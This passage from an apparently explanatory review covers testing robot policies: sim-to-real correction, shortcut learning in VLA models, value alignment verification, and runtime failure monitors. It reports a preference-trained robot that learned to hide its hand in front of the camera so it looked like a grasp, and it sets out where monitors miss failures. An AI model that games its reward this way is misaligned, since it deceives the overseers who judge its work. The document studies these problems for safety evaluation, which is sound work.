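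Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and N-SCORE to the results of an earlier study with five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. On the real robots, a conventional test would have used all 500 trials, while STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. In simulation, the conventional test would have used 2,000 trials, while STEP needed 1,280 and N-SCORE needed 598. In the apple-cutting task, STEP had not reached a result after 50 trials per policy, while N-SCORE reached one after 29.

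However, a graded score does not measure how often the robot finishes the task. A policy that always stops 90% of the way through a task has an average score of 0.9. One that finishes the task four times out of five and otherwise does nothing scores only 0.8, but an operator who needs finished work would prefer it.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials cost little money and break nothing, but a simulated success rate can be very wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Simulation can also overestimate success. In some simulators, a robot hand can sink into the object it is holding, so the object gets stuck instead of falling, and a grasp that would fail in reality counts as a success.

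Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They repeat each real trial in simulation, with a matching object in the same place, and measure how far apart the two scores are. The basic estimate is:

estimated real score = average score in the extra simulated trials + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched pairs

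For example, suppose that 1,000 simulated trials average 80%. In 60 matched pairs of trials, the real robot averages 70% and the simulated one 78%. The simulator overstates the robot's performance by 8 points in these pairs, so subtracting 8 from 80 gives an estimate of 72% for the real robot.

This correction is also uncertain, because it rests on only 60 pairs. Badithela and colleagues show that adding simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less from trial to trial than the real scores do. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. A simulator with exactly the right average score therefore doesn't help if it can't predict which trials will fail.

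Their experiments fit this pattern. A robot arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from a collection of about 120, and software built a simulated copy of each from a single photograph. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and simulation saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. For a version of π0, the VLA model described earlier, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. They then left out one of the four starting positions, which was harder than the rest in reality and in simulation. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot and simulator had not changed, so an operator cannot assume that a simulator that helped in one test will help in the next.

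A simulator may still be good at ranking policies. Gao and colleagues cite a study of six versions of a robot's policy on three kinds of task, in which the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92. The study also included a test that compared the policy's chosen actions with recorded demonstrations, without running the robot at all, but its results had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success.

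### Trials that affect each other

The methods above assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. This is often untrue for robots at work. A robot that sets down a crate crookedly makes the next crate harder to place, and a dirty camera can cause failures all morning.

In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe simulated factory work in which the robot does one job after another without anyone tidying up in between. They argue that each whole run of jobs should count as one trial, because counting each job separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

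Correlation between encounters can widen the interval considerably. Suppose the delivery robot's 200 encounters came from ten shifts of 20, and outcomes within a shift have a correlation of 0.2. A standard formula divides the number of encounters by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8. The 200 encounters then give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval for overall accuracy widens from 89–96% to 81–98%. Watching more shifts would narrow it much more than watching the same ten for longer. Sequential tests have the same weakness and could stop after a few good hours that all had the same cause.

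Similarly, a hundred trials with one cup give an operator good evidence about that cup but little about cups in general. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating a robot's success rate on unfamiliar objects to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that reported how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

A high success rate for single jobs can also be misleading. Lee and colleagues point out that a robot with a 95% success rate completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time if the outcomes are independent. If failures cluster, more shifts will have none, but the shifts that do have failures will have more of them.

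### Tests that don't resemble the real site

A confidence interval covers only chance variation within the test. It doesn't account for differences between the test and the place where the robot will work. In THE COLOSSEUM, a set of 20 robot tasks, testers changed 14 factors. Gao and colleagues report that single changes cut the success rates of five models by 30–50%, and that all the changes together cut them by at least 75%. The ranking of policies can also change. Abuelsamen describes a benchmark for two-handed robots in which the best policy under ordinary conditions was no longer the best when several conditions changed at once.

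An operator who knows how the trial conditions differ from those on site can easily correct part of the problem by weighting the success rate in each condition by the hours the site runs the robot in it. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of daytime trials and 70% of night-time trials. If 90% of the trials took place by day, its measured success rate is 92.5%. A site that runs the robot equally by day and by night should expect 82.5%.

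This only works for differences that somebody has thought of. The operator can get a better sample by picking moments at random from the robot's working hours on site and scoring the recordings against the specification. This sample can include conditions that nobody would have put in a test plan. But it will rarely include dangerous situations, so the operator still has to stage those and report the results separately.

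### Success that hides bad behaviour

A robot can also reach the right result in the wrong way. In one of the RoboLab tasks, a robot dropped a milk jug too early and missed the bin, and later put an orange that nobody had asked for in the bin. The run still counted as a success because the right objects ended up in the right place. Gao and colleagues note that a success rate may not show retries, help from a person or excessive force. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time with retries is worse than one that succeeds 90% of the time at the first attempt. Lee and colleagues note that a factory robot may earn the same score whether it places a part gently or drops it into position.

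Yang and colleagues therefore have the simulator record events such as grasping the wrong object or colliding with something. They also measure how far the gripper travels and how smoothly it moves. These measures can't replace the success rate. Of the five models tested, the one with the smoothest average movement completed only 7% of its tasks, while the most successful completed 28%.

For a real robot, the specification can list forbidden events as well as the desired result, with a separate row for each in the error matrix. The operator would then count "delivered the tray" and "delivered the tray without touching anyone" separately. It helps if at least one measure was not used in training, because a policy can learn to score well on a measure without having the quality it is meant to track. A robot that succeeds may still be using a strategy that nobody intended, and detecting this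 takes tests that probe the robot's goal.

### Re-testing a robot that keeps learning

A measured success rate applies only to the policy that was running during the test, and some robots' policies now change quickly. Gao and colleagues describe a method that lets a robot practise a task and learn small corrections to its actions. With at most ten minutes of practice data per task, successes across four fast-moving tasks rose from 50 to 116 out of 120 trials. A success rate measured before the practice would have greatly underestimated how often the robot succeeded afterwards.

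Further training can also make a robot worse at something it used to do well, and the average success rate may not show it. Suppose a robot has ten skills, each with a 90% success rate. If an update raises nine of them to 95% and cuts the tenth to 50%, the average rises to 90.5%. If the tenth skill is stopping for people, the operator should reject the update.

Gao and colleagues recommend testing a new policy before releasing it and recording which version controlled the robot during each run. Robots in the same fleet may run different versions for a while, so a success rate for the whole fleet would mix their results. The operator also needs to be able to restore the previous policy's parameters along with the matching control software and settings, because an old policy may not work properly with newer software or settings.

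A practical re-test uses a fixed set of situations that covers every important skill, and runs the old and new policies on each as matched pairs. Training must not use these situations, or the new policy will look better on them than it is elsewhere. Testing more skills also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an operator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the total accepted risk by the number of tests. Snyder and colleagues did this when they compared two policies on three tasks, accepting a 1% risk on each for a total of 3%.

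Stricter tests need more trials, and a test that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one. Rare violations are the hardest to re-test, because 3,000 clean trials with the old policy don't count towards testing a new one. An operator who can't repeat them after every update can combine several updates into one release, or stop the robot from learning between releases. Repairing a single fault across a fleet, as Waymo did with its robotaxis around school buses, raises the same problem because the repair changes the policy.

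## How can tests reveal a strategy or goal that nobody intended?

A tester can expose an unintended strategy by putting the robot in a situation where that strategy and the intended one lead to different actions. Ordinary test runs seldom do this, because they resemble the training runs, in which both strategies scored well. For example, if the butter always stood in the same spot during training, a robot that learned to reach for that spot will do as well as one that learned to look for butter. The tester can tell which strategy the robot learned by moving the butter.

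### How a policy can score well for the wrong reason

One cause of unintended strategies is a flawed reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from a joint project with DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A computer fitted a reward function to their choices, and the policy trained to maximize that reward. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to hold the robot's hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved the problem for that task.

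Replacing the human judge with a machine can produce the same kind of failure. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model judged from images whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The reward rose during training, which made training appear to be going well, but the robot never succeeded. The model often gave the reward too early, such as before the robot had finished assembling a nut.

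Imitation learning doesn't need a reward, but a coincidence in the demonstrations can still teach a robot a strategy that nobody intended. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, gave the VLA model π0 further training on two tasks with a real robot arm. The demonstrations of the first task all used one camera position, and those of the second all used another. When the researchers asked for the second task but used the first camera position, the robot did the first task. It had learned a shortcut, meaning that its actions depended on something irrelevant that happened to accompany the task in training.

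Large robot datasets are prone to such coincidences because they combine batches of recordings from different places, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues quantify the problem with normalised mutual information. This measure is 0 if the camera angle gives no information about the task and 1 if it gives the task away completely. For two equally large batches with no angles or tasks in common, it equals:

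4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two batches, in bits. If each batch has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each batch has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, in every combination, the angles add 2 bits per batch and so do the tasks. C is then 8, and the measure falls to a third.

More variety helps only if it is independent of the task. In simulation, the researchers raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. One model's success rate on new combinations of angle and task fell to zero. On the real robot, recording a third object from both camera positions, as a "bridge" between the two batches, raised the success rate on the swapped combinations from 20% to 75%.

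### Does the policy use the instruction?

The simplest test is to delete the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues did this on the simulated LIBERO tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). Without an instruction, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA model, fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%. The rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, a successor to π0, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0 itself.

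In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% without instructions and 98.4% with them, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. In another group, where every task used the same scene, it scored 10% without instructions. *LangForce* (2026) went further by training a model without instructions. On 24 tasks from a different benchmark, that model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. A benchmark with such a small gap provides almost no evidence of whether a robot follows instructions.

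A more informative test is to keep the scene unchanged and ask the robot to do a different task that is also possible there. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and the object from the original training task in 65.6%. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7% of runs, and in 78.6% it completed the original training task instead.

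They then repeated one group of these tasks without the object used in the training task. The average success rate across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore been drawing the arm away from the requested one, but it cannot have been the only problem, since most runs still failed.

Rewording an instruction is a weak test of whether a robot follows it, because a robot that ignores the instruction can still pass. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Rewording cut success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points because the instructions had little effect on what it did. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero.

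A tester should therefore check both that the robot does the same thing when only the wording changes and that it does something different when the goal changes. A robot that ignores language passes the first test but fails the second.

### Does the policy look for the object?

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which moving the objects cut two well-known models' success rates to zero. Another model, π0.5, did better, but its highest success rate on any group of tasks was 38%. The researchers also tried changes that should have stopped the robot from grasping. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup and carried on. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood.

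Where a robot goes wrong is often more informative than the fact that it failed. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where the gripper first closed and used two tests to separate two kinds of shortcut in six VLA models.

In the first test, the requested object and another one swapped places while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models almost always reached for the requested object's old place. π0.5 usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm to the old place.

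In the second test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still went to the scene's usual target, and the researchers call this a scene shortcut. π0 and a variant of it went to the place where the requested object had stood in the training scenes for that object, and π0.5 usually did too. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut, because the instruction affects the arm only by selecting a memorised place.

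An operator could use the following changes in much the same way.

| Change | Intended behaviour | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction | No reliable success at any one task | Success suggests that the scene selects the action |
| Ask for another object in the same scene | The arm goes to the new object | Going to the usual object suggests a scene shortcut |
| Move the object | The arm follows the object | Going to the old place suggests a memorised position; fumbling at the new place suggests trouble with reaching or gripping |
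| Remove the object | No grasp | A grasp at nothing suggests that the movement doesn't depend on seeing the object |
| Reword the instruction | No change | A change suggests reliance on particular words |
| Change the background or lighting | No change | A different strategy suggests that the background influences the choice |

Reporting results for each change separately helps, because an average hides which change caused the problem. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official LIBERO-PRO protocol, which uses 200 runs for each kind of change in each group of tasks.

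A good result may also need explaining. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped surprisingly well with changes in lighting. When they blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs, using only the wrist camera. The models tolerated poor lighting mainly because the wrist camera's close-up view changed little, so keeping that camera clean is especially important on such a robot.

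Newer models do better on some of these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an 87.8% success rate across all seven LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, although new camera angles and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Training on more varied scenes accounts for some of the progress since 2025. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs, its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose for the arm.

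Changing one thing at a time has weaknesses. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced performance more than expected from testing each change separately, so a robot that passes each test may still fail when the camera and the lighting change together. It can also be hard to change only one thing, since moving an object may also make it harder to reach. The main weakness is that the tester has to think of the change. Few people would test whether the colour of the wall affects how a robot picks up a book, and a planted behaviour stays hidden unless the tester happens to present its trigger.

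### Value alignment verification

A more ambitious approach is to look for a short list of questions that proves a robot has the right goal. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test, which takes a few minutes but is meant to predict how somebody will drive for years.

Their definition starts with a reward function R that describes what the human wants. The value of a state is the total reward that a robot can expect to collect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. V*(s) is the value of state s if the robot acts as well as possible under R, and Vπ(s) is the value if it follows its actual policy π. The policy is ε-aligned if:

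V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε, for every state s

In other words, wherever the robot starts, it loses at most ε compared with the best possible behaviour. Exact alignment means that ε is 0. The condition covers every state, so good behaviour in common situations can't compensate for a large loss in a rare one.

The task is then to find the smallest set of questions that separates aligned from misaligned robots, within chosen limits on how often the test may pass a bad robot or fail a good one. Brown and colleagues consider four kinds of question:

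- A reward query asks how much reward the robot's own reward function gives to a state.
- A value query asks how much total reward the robot expects from a state, or from taking a particular action there.
- A preference query presents two possible runs and asks which one the robot's reward function ranks higher.
- An action query puts the robot in a state and records what it does.

Two assumptions keep the list short. The first is that the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of known features of a state, such as distance travelled or contact with a person. The human and the robot use the same features but may weight them differently. The second is that the robot is rational, so it always chooses an action that is best under its own reward function. If both hold, a tester who knows the weights can work out what the robot will do in every state, including untested ones.

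### An example with two features

Suppose a hospital delivery robot should avoid wet floors unless the detour is very long. The human's reward function subtracts 1 point for each metre of dry floor and 5 points for each metre of wet floor. For simplicity, the robot has to choose a route on only two trips, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

| Trip | Route across the wet floor | Dry detour | Better route for the human |
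|---|---|---|---|
| To the pharmacy | 20 m dry + 20 m wet = 120 points | 70 m dry = 70 points | Dry detour |
| To the linen room | 10 m dry + 10 m wet = 60 points | 100 m dry = 100 points | Wet route |

Suppose the robot's own reward function subtracts a points for each dry metre and b points for each wet one. The robot takes the right route to the pharmacy if 70a is less than 20a + 20b, which simplifies to b > 2.5a. It takes the right route to the linen room if 10a + 10b is less than 100a, which simplifies to b < 9a. Any robot whose weights meet both conditions is exactly aligned in this building.

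A robot with penalties of 1 and 4 passes, although its reward function differs from the human's. One with penalties of 1 and 2 crosses the wet floor to the pharmacy. Under the human's reward function, this loses 120 points instead of 70, so the robot is ε-aligned only if ε is at least 50. A robot with no penalty for either floor has no reason to prefer either route. It may by chance take both correct routes during the test and the wrong ones afterwards, so the conditions have to be strict inequalities.

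The tester can check the conditions with two reward queries, one for each kind of floor, which reveal a and b. Value queries give the same information indirectly, because the expected totals at two points a metre apart on a route differ by the penalty for that metre. Two preference queries, one for each pair of routes, test the inequalities without revealing the weights. Action queries are weaker, because a robot that takes the right route once might take the other next time. Brown and colleagues show that action queries alone can never prove exact alignment.

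More trips don't necessarily require more questions. Suppose a third trip has two possible routes, one with 10 m of dry floor and 10 m of wet floor, and the other with 30 m of dry floor. The human prefers the dry route, and so does any robot for which b > 2a. Every robot that passes the pharmacy question already meets this condition, so the tester can leave the third trip out. In a large building, most conditions are redundant in this way. With k features, the tester needs at most k reward queries to recover the weights, however many states there are.

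Brown and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps. On one map, the robot had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, and two preference queries were enough to verify any rational robot. They also tried a driving simulator, where the tester compared pairs of runs instead of writing down a reward function. With simulated human answers, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real human answers, the test was 72% accurate.

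### Do the assumptions fit a neural policy?

A policy that learned by imitation usually has no reward function, so reward or value queries have nothing to measure. Amin and colleagues' method does train a value function, but it only predicts success, and the policy doesn't always take the action with the highest predicted value.

A short test depends on predicting what the robot will do next from the goal it seems to have. Calling the robot rational isn't enough to make that prediction, because every policy is optimal under a reward function that gives zero everywhere. π0.5 sometimes reached for the moved object but usually reached for its old place. A tester who saw only a few runs in which it reached for the object, and concluded that this was its goal, would be wrong about most of the other runs.

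The assumption of shared features is the hardest to defend. Suppose a blue line on the floor marked every route the delivery robot was supposed to take in training. A robot that only follows the blue line would answer both questions in the example correctly, then go the wrong way after somebody repainted the floor. The test can't detect this because the blue line isn't one of its two features. Similarly, "at the butter" and "where the butter usually stands" describe the same place in every training scene, so asking more questions about those scenes can't distinguish them.

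Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be very complex and can come from a neural network. They add that tests based on actions or preferences only require the tester's reward function to be roughly linear, so a tester could use them on a robot that works directly from camera images. This makes the method more widely usable, but the test is no longer a proof.

Their work is still a good guide to choosing tests. A question is useful if its answer depends on which of several rival goals the robot has learned, and moving the butter is an action query of this kind. An operator could list the plausible shortcuts, find a situation where each one leads to a different action from the intended goal, and skip situations that only repeat a distinction already tested.

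### Tracing a behaviour to demonstrations

When nobody can guess the shortcut, the training data may help. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without training the model again. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted this technique to robots that learn by imitation. Their influence score for a demonstration is:

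influence = −(∇J)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

The last term, ∇ℓ, describes how the loss on the demonstration changes as the network's parameters change. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the whole training set constrains those parameters, and ∇J describes how the robot's expected performance changes with them. A positive influence means that giving the demonstration more weight in training should improve the robot's performance.

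Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because performance depends on how objects move in the real world, so CUPID estimates the influence from recorded runs. For every action in a run, it calculates how much the demonstration made that action more likely, and adds up these effects. It multiplies the total by +1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then averages the results over all the runs. Suppose a demonstration's total is 2 in each of three failed runs and 1 in each of two successful ones. Its score is (−6 + 2) / 5, or −0.8, so the operator should consider removing it.

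Agia and colleagues tested this on a shortcut they had built into the data. A real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. The training set contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls had a white background. In front of a white background, the trained robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. CUPID gave low scores to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. After the researchers removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrained the policy, the robot succeeded in 84% of runs. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates, 27–63% and 65–94%, don't overlap.

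An older method, which looks for differences between successful and failed runs, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause. The failures did happen when a book lay on top, but the background made the robot choose the wrong movement.

In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a larger container. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid and the rest showed it being picked up, and the trained robot always slid it. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which couldn't be seen from outside, and sliding failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations, although it had no successful runs to compare them with. Retraining on the data it selected raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. Two methods that considered demonstration quality did worse here because they rated the more varied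 pick-up movements as poor.

In the dissertation quoted earlier, Agia presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures after a robot has gone into service. The main obstacle for most operators is that it requires the policy's parameters and training data. It also takes about as much computing as training the policy, and its scores can be noisy when there are few runs. The real-robot experiments used 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, far less data than the thousands of hours used to train a large VLA model. CUPID doesn't explain its scores, so somebody has to look at the lowest-scoring demonstrations and work out what they have in common, such as a white background.

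### Looking inside the policy

Looking at a network's internal activity can show why a robot fails a test. Zhang and colleagues first looked at attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input affects the processing of another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the word for the bottle to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0, the attention didn't follow the bottle. So π0.5 had information about where the bottle was, even though the arm usually went to the old place.

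The researchers tested whether that information affected the arm by blocking two routes through the network, one at a time. On the first route, the instruction affects how the network processes the image, and the image then guides the action. On the second, the instruction affects the action directly. The intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs, under a stricter count than before. That number fell to 0 when the researchers blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. The network was already using the object's position, but the direct route usually overrode it.

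Ordinary tests could not have revealed this, because both routes led to the same place in the original scenes. Even with the direct route blocked, π0.5 reached the object there in 199 of 200 runs. Guided by the diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues strengthened the first route and suppressed the second as the model calculated each movement. This raised its success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without any new training.

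In a more drastic intervention, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the policy was working on another task in a different scene. π0.5 repeated the old task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. Another model, which combines images and actions differently, did so in 52.1% of runs. If the recorded activity had represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have gone to the cup in the new scene.

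They also replayed recorded activity on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm released its grip at the recorded position. The arm picked up a different block if one stood where the original had been; otherwise, its gripper closed on nothing.

In the simulated experiments, Grant and colleagues overwrote activity in the part of the network that generates movements. If that activity already specifies a nearly finished movement, inserting it will reproduce the movement regardless of what the rest of the network represents about the scene. The experiments are therefore good evidence that this part of the network works with positions in space, but weaker evidence that the whole policy has no representation of the object.

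Researchers have also tried to translate internal activity into recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can name. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLA models and found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space.

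But a feature with a sensible name can still be misleading. If the soup always stood in the same place during training, a feature that seems to respond to the soup may instead respond to the place. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that robot policies may not contain clean concepts at all, because a robot can complete a task without any understanding that would carry over to a new one.

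A close statistical match isn't enough either. One kind of autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when Grant and colleagues put its output back into the network, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. They could also use simple statistical tools to recover the instruction from the models' internal activity, even in models whose behaviour barely depended on the instruction. They therefore accept a feature as an explanation only if changing it changes what the robot does in a run.

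## How can a monitor notice that a robot is going wrong while it works?

A monitor can look for camera images unlike those in good runs, plans that keep changing, internal activity that resembles earlier failures, slow progress, or a next action that is likely to end badly. In experiments, the best monitors catch most failures, often well before the run ends, but many also raise a lot of false alarms. Monitors are weakest when a robot does the wrong thing smoothly, so robots also need simple limits on speed, position and force.

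After an alarm, the robot can stop, go back a step or ask for help. Several monitors learn only from good runs, because examples of failure are hard to gather. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all.

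### Disagreement between successive plans

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes, combines a fast check for erratic movement with a slow check for lack of progress. Many policies plan further ahead than they act, so the fast check can compare successive plans where they overlap. Suppose a policy plans 50 steps, carries out 25 and then plans again. The old plan covers steps 1 to 50 and the new one steps 26 to 75, so both cover steps 26 to 50. In a good run, the two plans should roughly agree about those steps. If one passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, the robot may hit the obstacle.

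Two plans can also differ for harmless reasons. Many policies start each plan from random numbers, so the same camera image can lead to a route on the left or on the right, and either would work. Sentinel therefore generates a whole batch of plans each time. It compares the old batch with the new one over the shared steps, using a statistical distance D that is close to zero if both contain the same mix of plans. It then adds up the distances:

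total discrepancy = D(batches 1 and 2) + D(batches 2 and 3) + … + D(latest two batches)

Adding up the results of the comparisons can reveal a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run, even if no single result looks unusual. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold calculated from good runs.

### Asking a vision-language model about progress

A robot that stalls or drifts away from its task can still have consistent plans, so Sentinel also sends the video so far to a general vision-language model, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons about what the robot has done, then outputs "ok" or "failure".

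In Agia's tests, one such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that the delay matters less when a robot is merely failing to make progress, because such a robot rarely needs to be stopped at once. That is reasonable, but a robot that is carefully placing a plastic bowl on a hot stove does need to be stopped at once.

Agia tested both checks on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. In tests that mostly caused erratic movement, the consistency check caught 99% of failures with a 6% false alarm rate. Adding the vision-language model raised these figures to 100% and 13%. The model needed video to be useful, since it flagged every run, good or bad, when given only a single picture. In other simulated tests, where the robots mostly kept moving smoothly as they failed, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. The two checks together caught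 93%, and the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

A real robot then pushed a chair towards a target position in ten successful runs and ten failed ones. The consistency check caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm. With so few runs, the 95% Wilson intervals extend down to 72% for the detection rate and up to 40% for the false alarm rate.

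### Unfamiliar inputs and undecided plans

Unfamiliar camera images are an early warning sign, but a robot can often cope with them. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the images are unfamiliar will therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. Römer and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER that raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the policy also seems uncertain about which action to take.

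FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has random parameters that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from good runs. The second becomes accurate on similar observations but stays inaccurate on others, so a large gap between the two outputs suggests that the robot is seeing something new. Both networks take as input the policy's internal summary of the images, which leaves out many details that don't affect the robot's actions.

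To measure indecision, FIPER generates a batch of plans, divides the space around the robot into cells and counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each cell at a given moment. If a share p of the plans falls in a cell, the entropy is:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all the cells)

If eight plans all fall in one cell, the entropy is 0. If four pass an obstacle on the left and four on the right, it is 1, even though the two groups are far apart. If every plan falls in a different cell, it is 3. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two good routes from real confusion, which a simple measure of spread would not. FIPER adds up both scores over the last few moments, so a single odd image rarely causes an alarm.

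Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. On average, it caught 91% of failures and raised its first alarm 30% of the way through the time allowed for a run. Its false alarm rate was 35%. When either sign alone was enough to raise an alarm, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of good runs.

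### Where to set the threshold

Every monitor of this kind needs a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing one from a set of good runs, called calibration runs. In the simplest version that Römer and colleagues describe, the operator notes the highest score in each of M calibration runs, sorts these scores from smallest to largest and picks number k:

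k = (M + 1) × (1 − target false alarm rate), rounded up

With 50 good runs and a target of 5%, this gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest score, which is the second highest.

This works because a new good run that resembles the other 50 is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. If the operator picked the 48th score instead, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the target.

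The 3.9% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that an operator might collect. One operator's runs may be unusually smooth, which makes the threshold too low. For any one set, there is about a 28% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 5%. A 5% target needs at least 19 good runs. With ten, even setting the threshold at the highest score leaves a false alarm probability of 1 in 11, or 9%. Agia's chair test and both of FIPER's real tasks used ten.

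The calculation also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If an operator calibrates a monitor by day and uses it at night, good runs may get higher scores and cause many more false alarms. A similar mismatch may explain why FIPER's false alarm rate was 16% with thresholds that aimed for between 1% and 10%. The tests included good runs with altered objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The 35% quoted above came from a more sensitive threshold that has no guarantee.

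Conformal prediction gives no guarantee about missed failures. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target but misses every failure. To estimate the detection rate, an operator still needs to observe some failures.

### The policy's internal activity

A monitor can detect signs of failure in a policy's internal activity while the robot works. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor of the same name for VLA models. The researchers ran a policy on several tasks, saved the activity in its final layer and labelled each run a success or a failure. They then trained a small network to compute a failure score from this activity. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, one VLA model's activity moved into the same region during failures on quite different tasks. In one run, it entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

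The researchers then tested SAFE on tasks that were not in its training. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and SAFE averaged 0.78 on new simulated tasks. The researchers also recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks with a real arm. No monitor they tried scored above 0.64 on new real-arm tasks. They suggest this is because the real failures were more varied.

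The threshold was also less reliable on new tasks. When SAFE was calibrated on familiar tasks and applied to new ones, its false alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

Labelling a whole run as a failure also mislabels the parts that went well. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the label treats the good grasp as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to find the part that went wrong, without needing anyone to mark when the failure began. Training compares the monitor's highest score in a failed run with its highest score in a good one, and pushes the two apart. It then finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score, treats this as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

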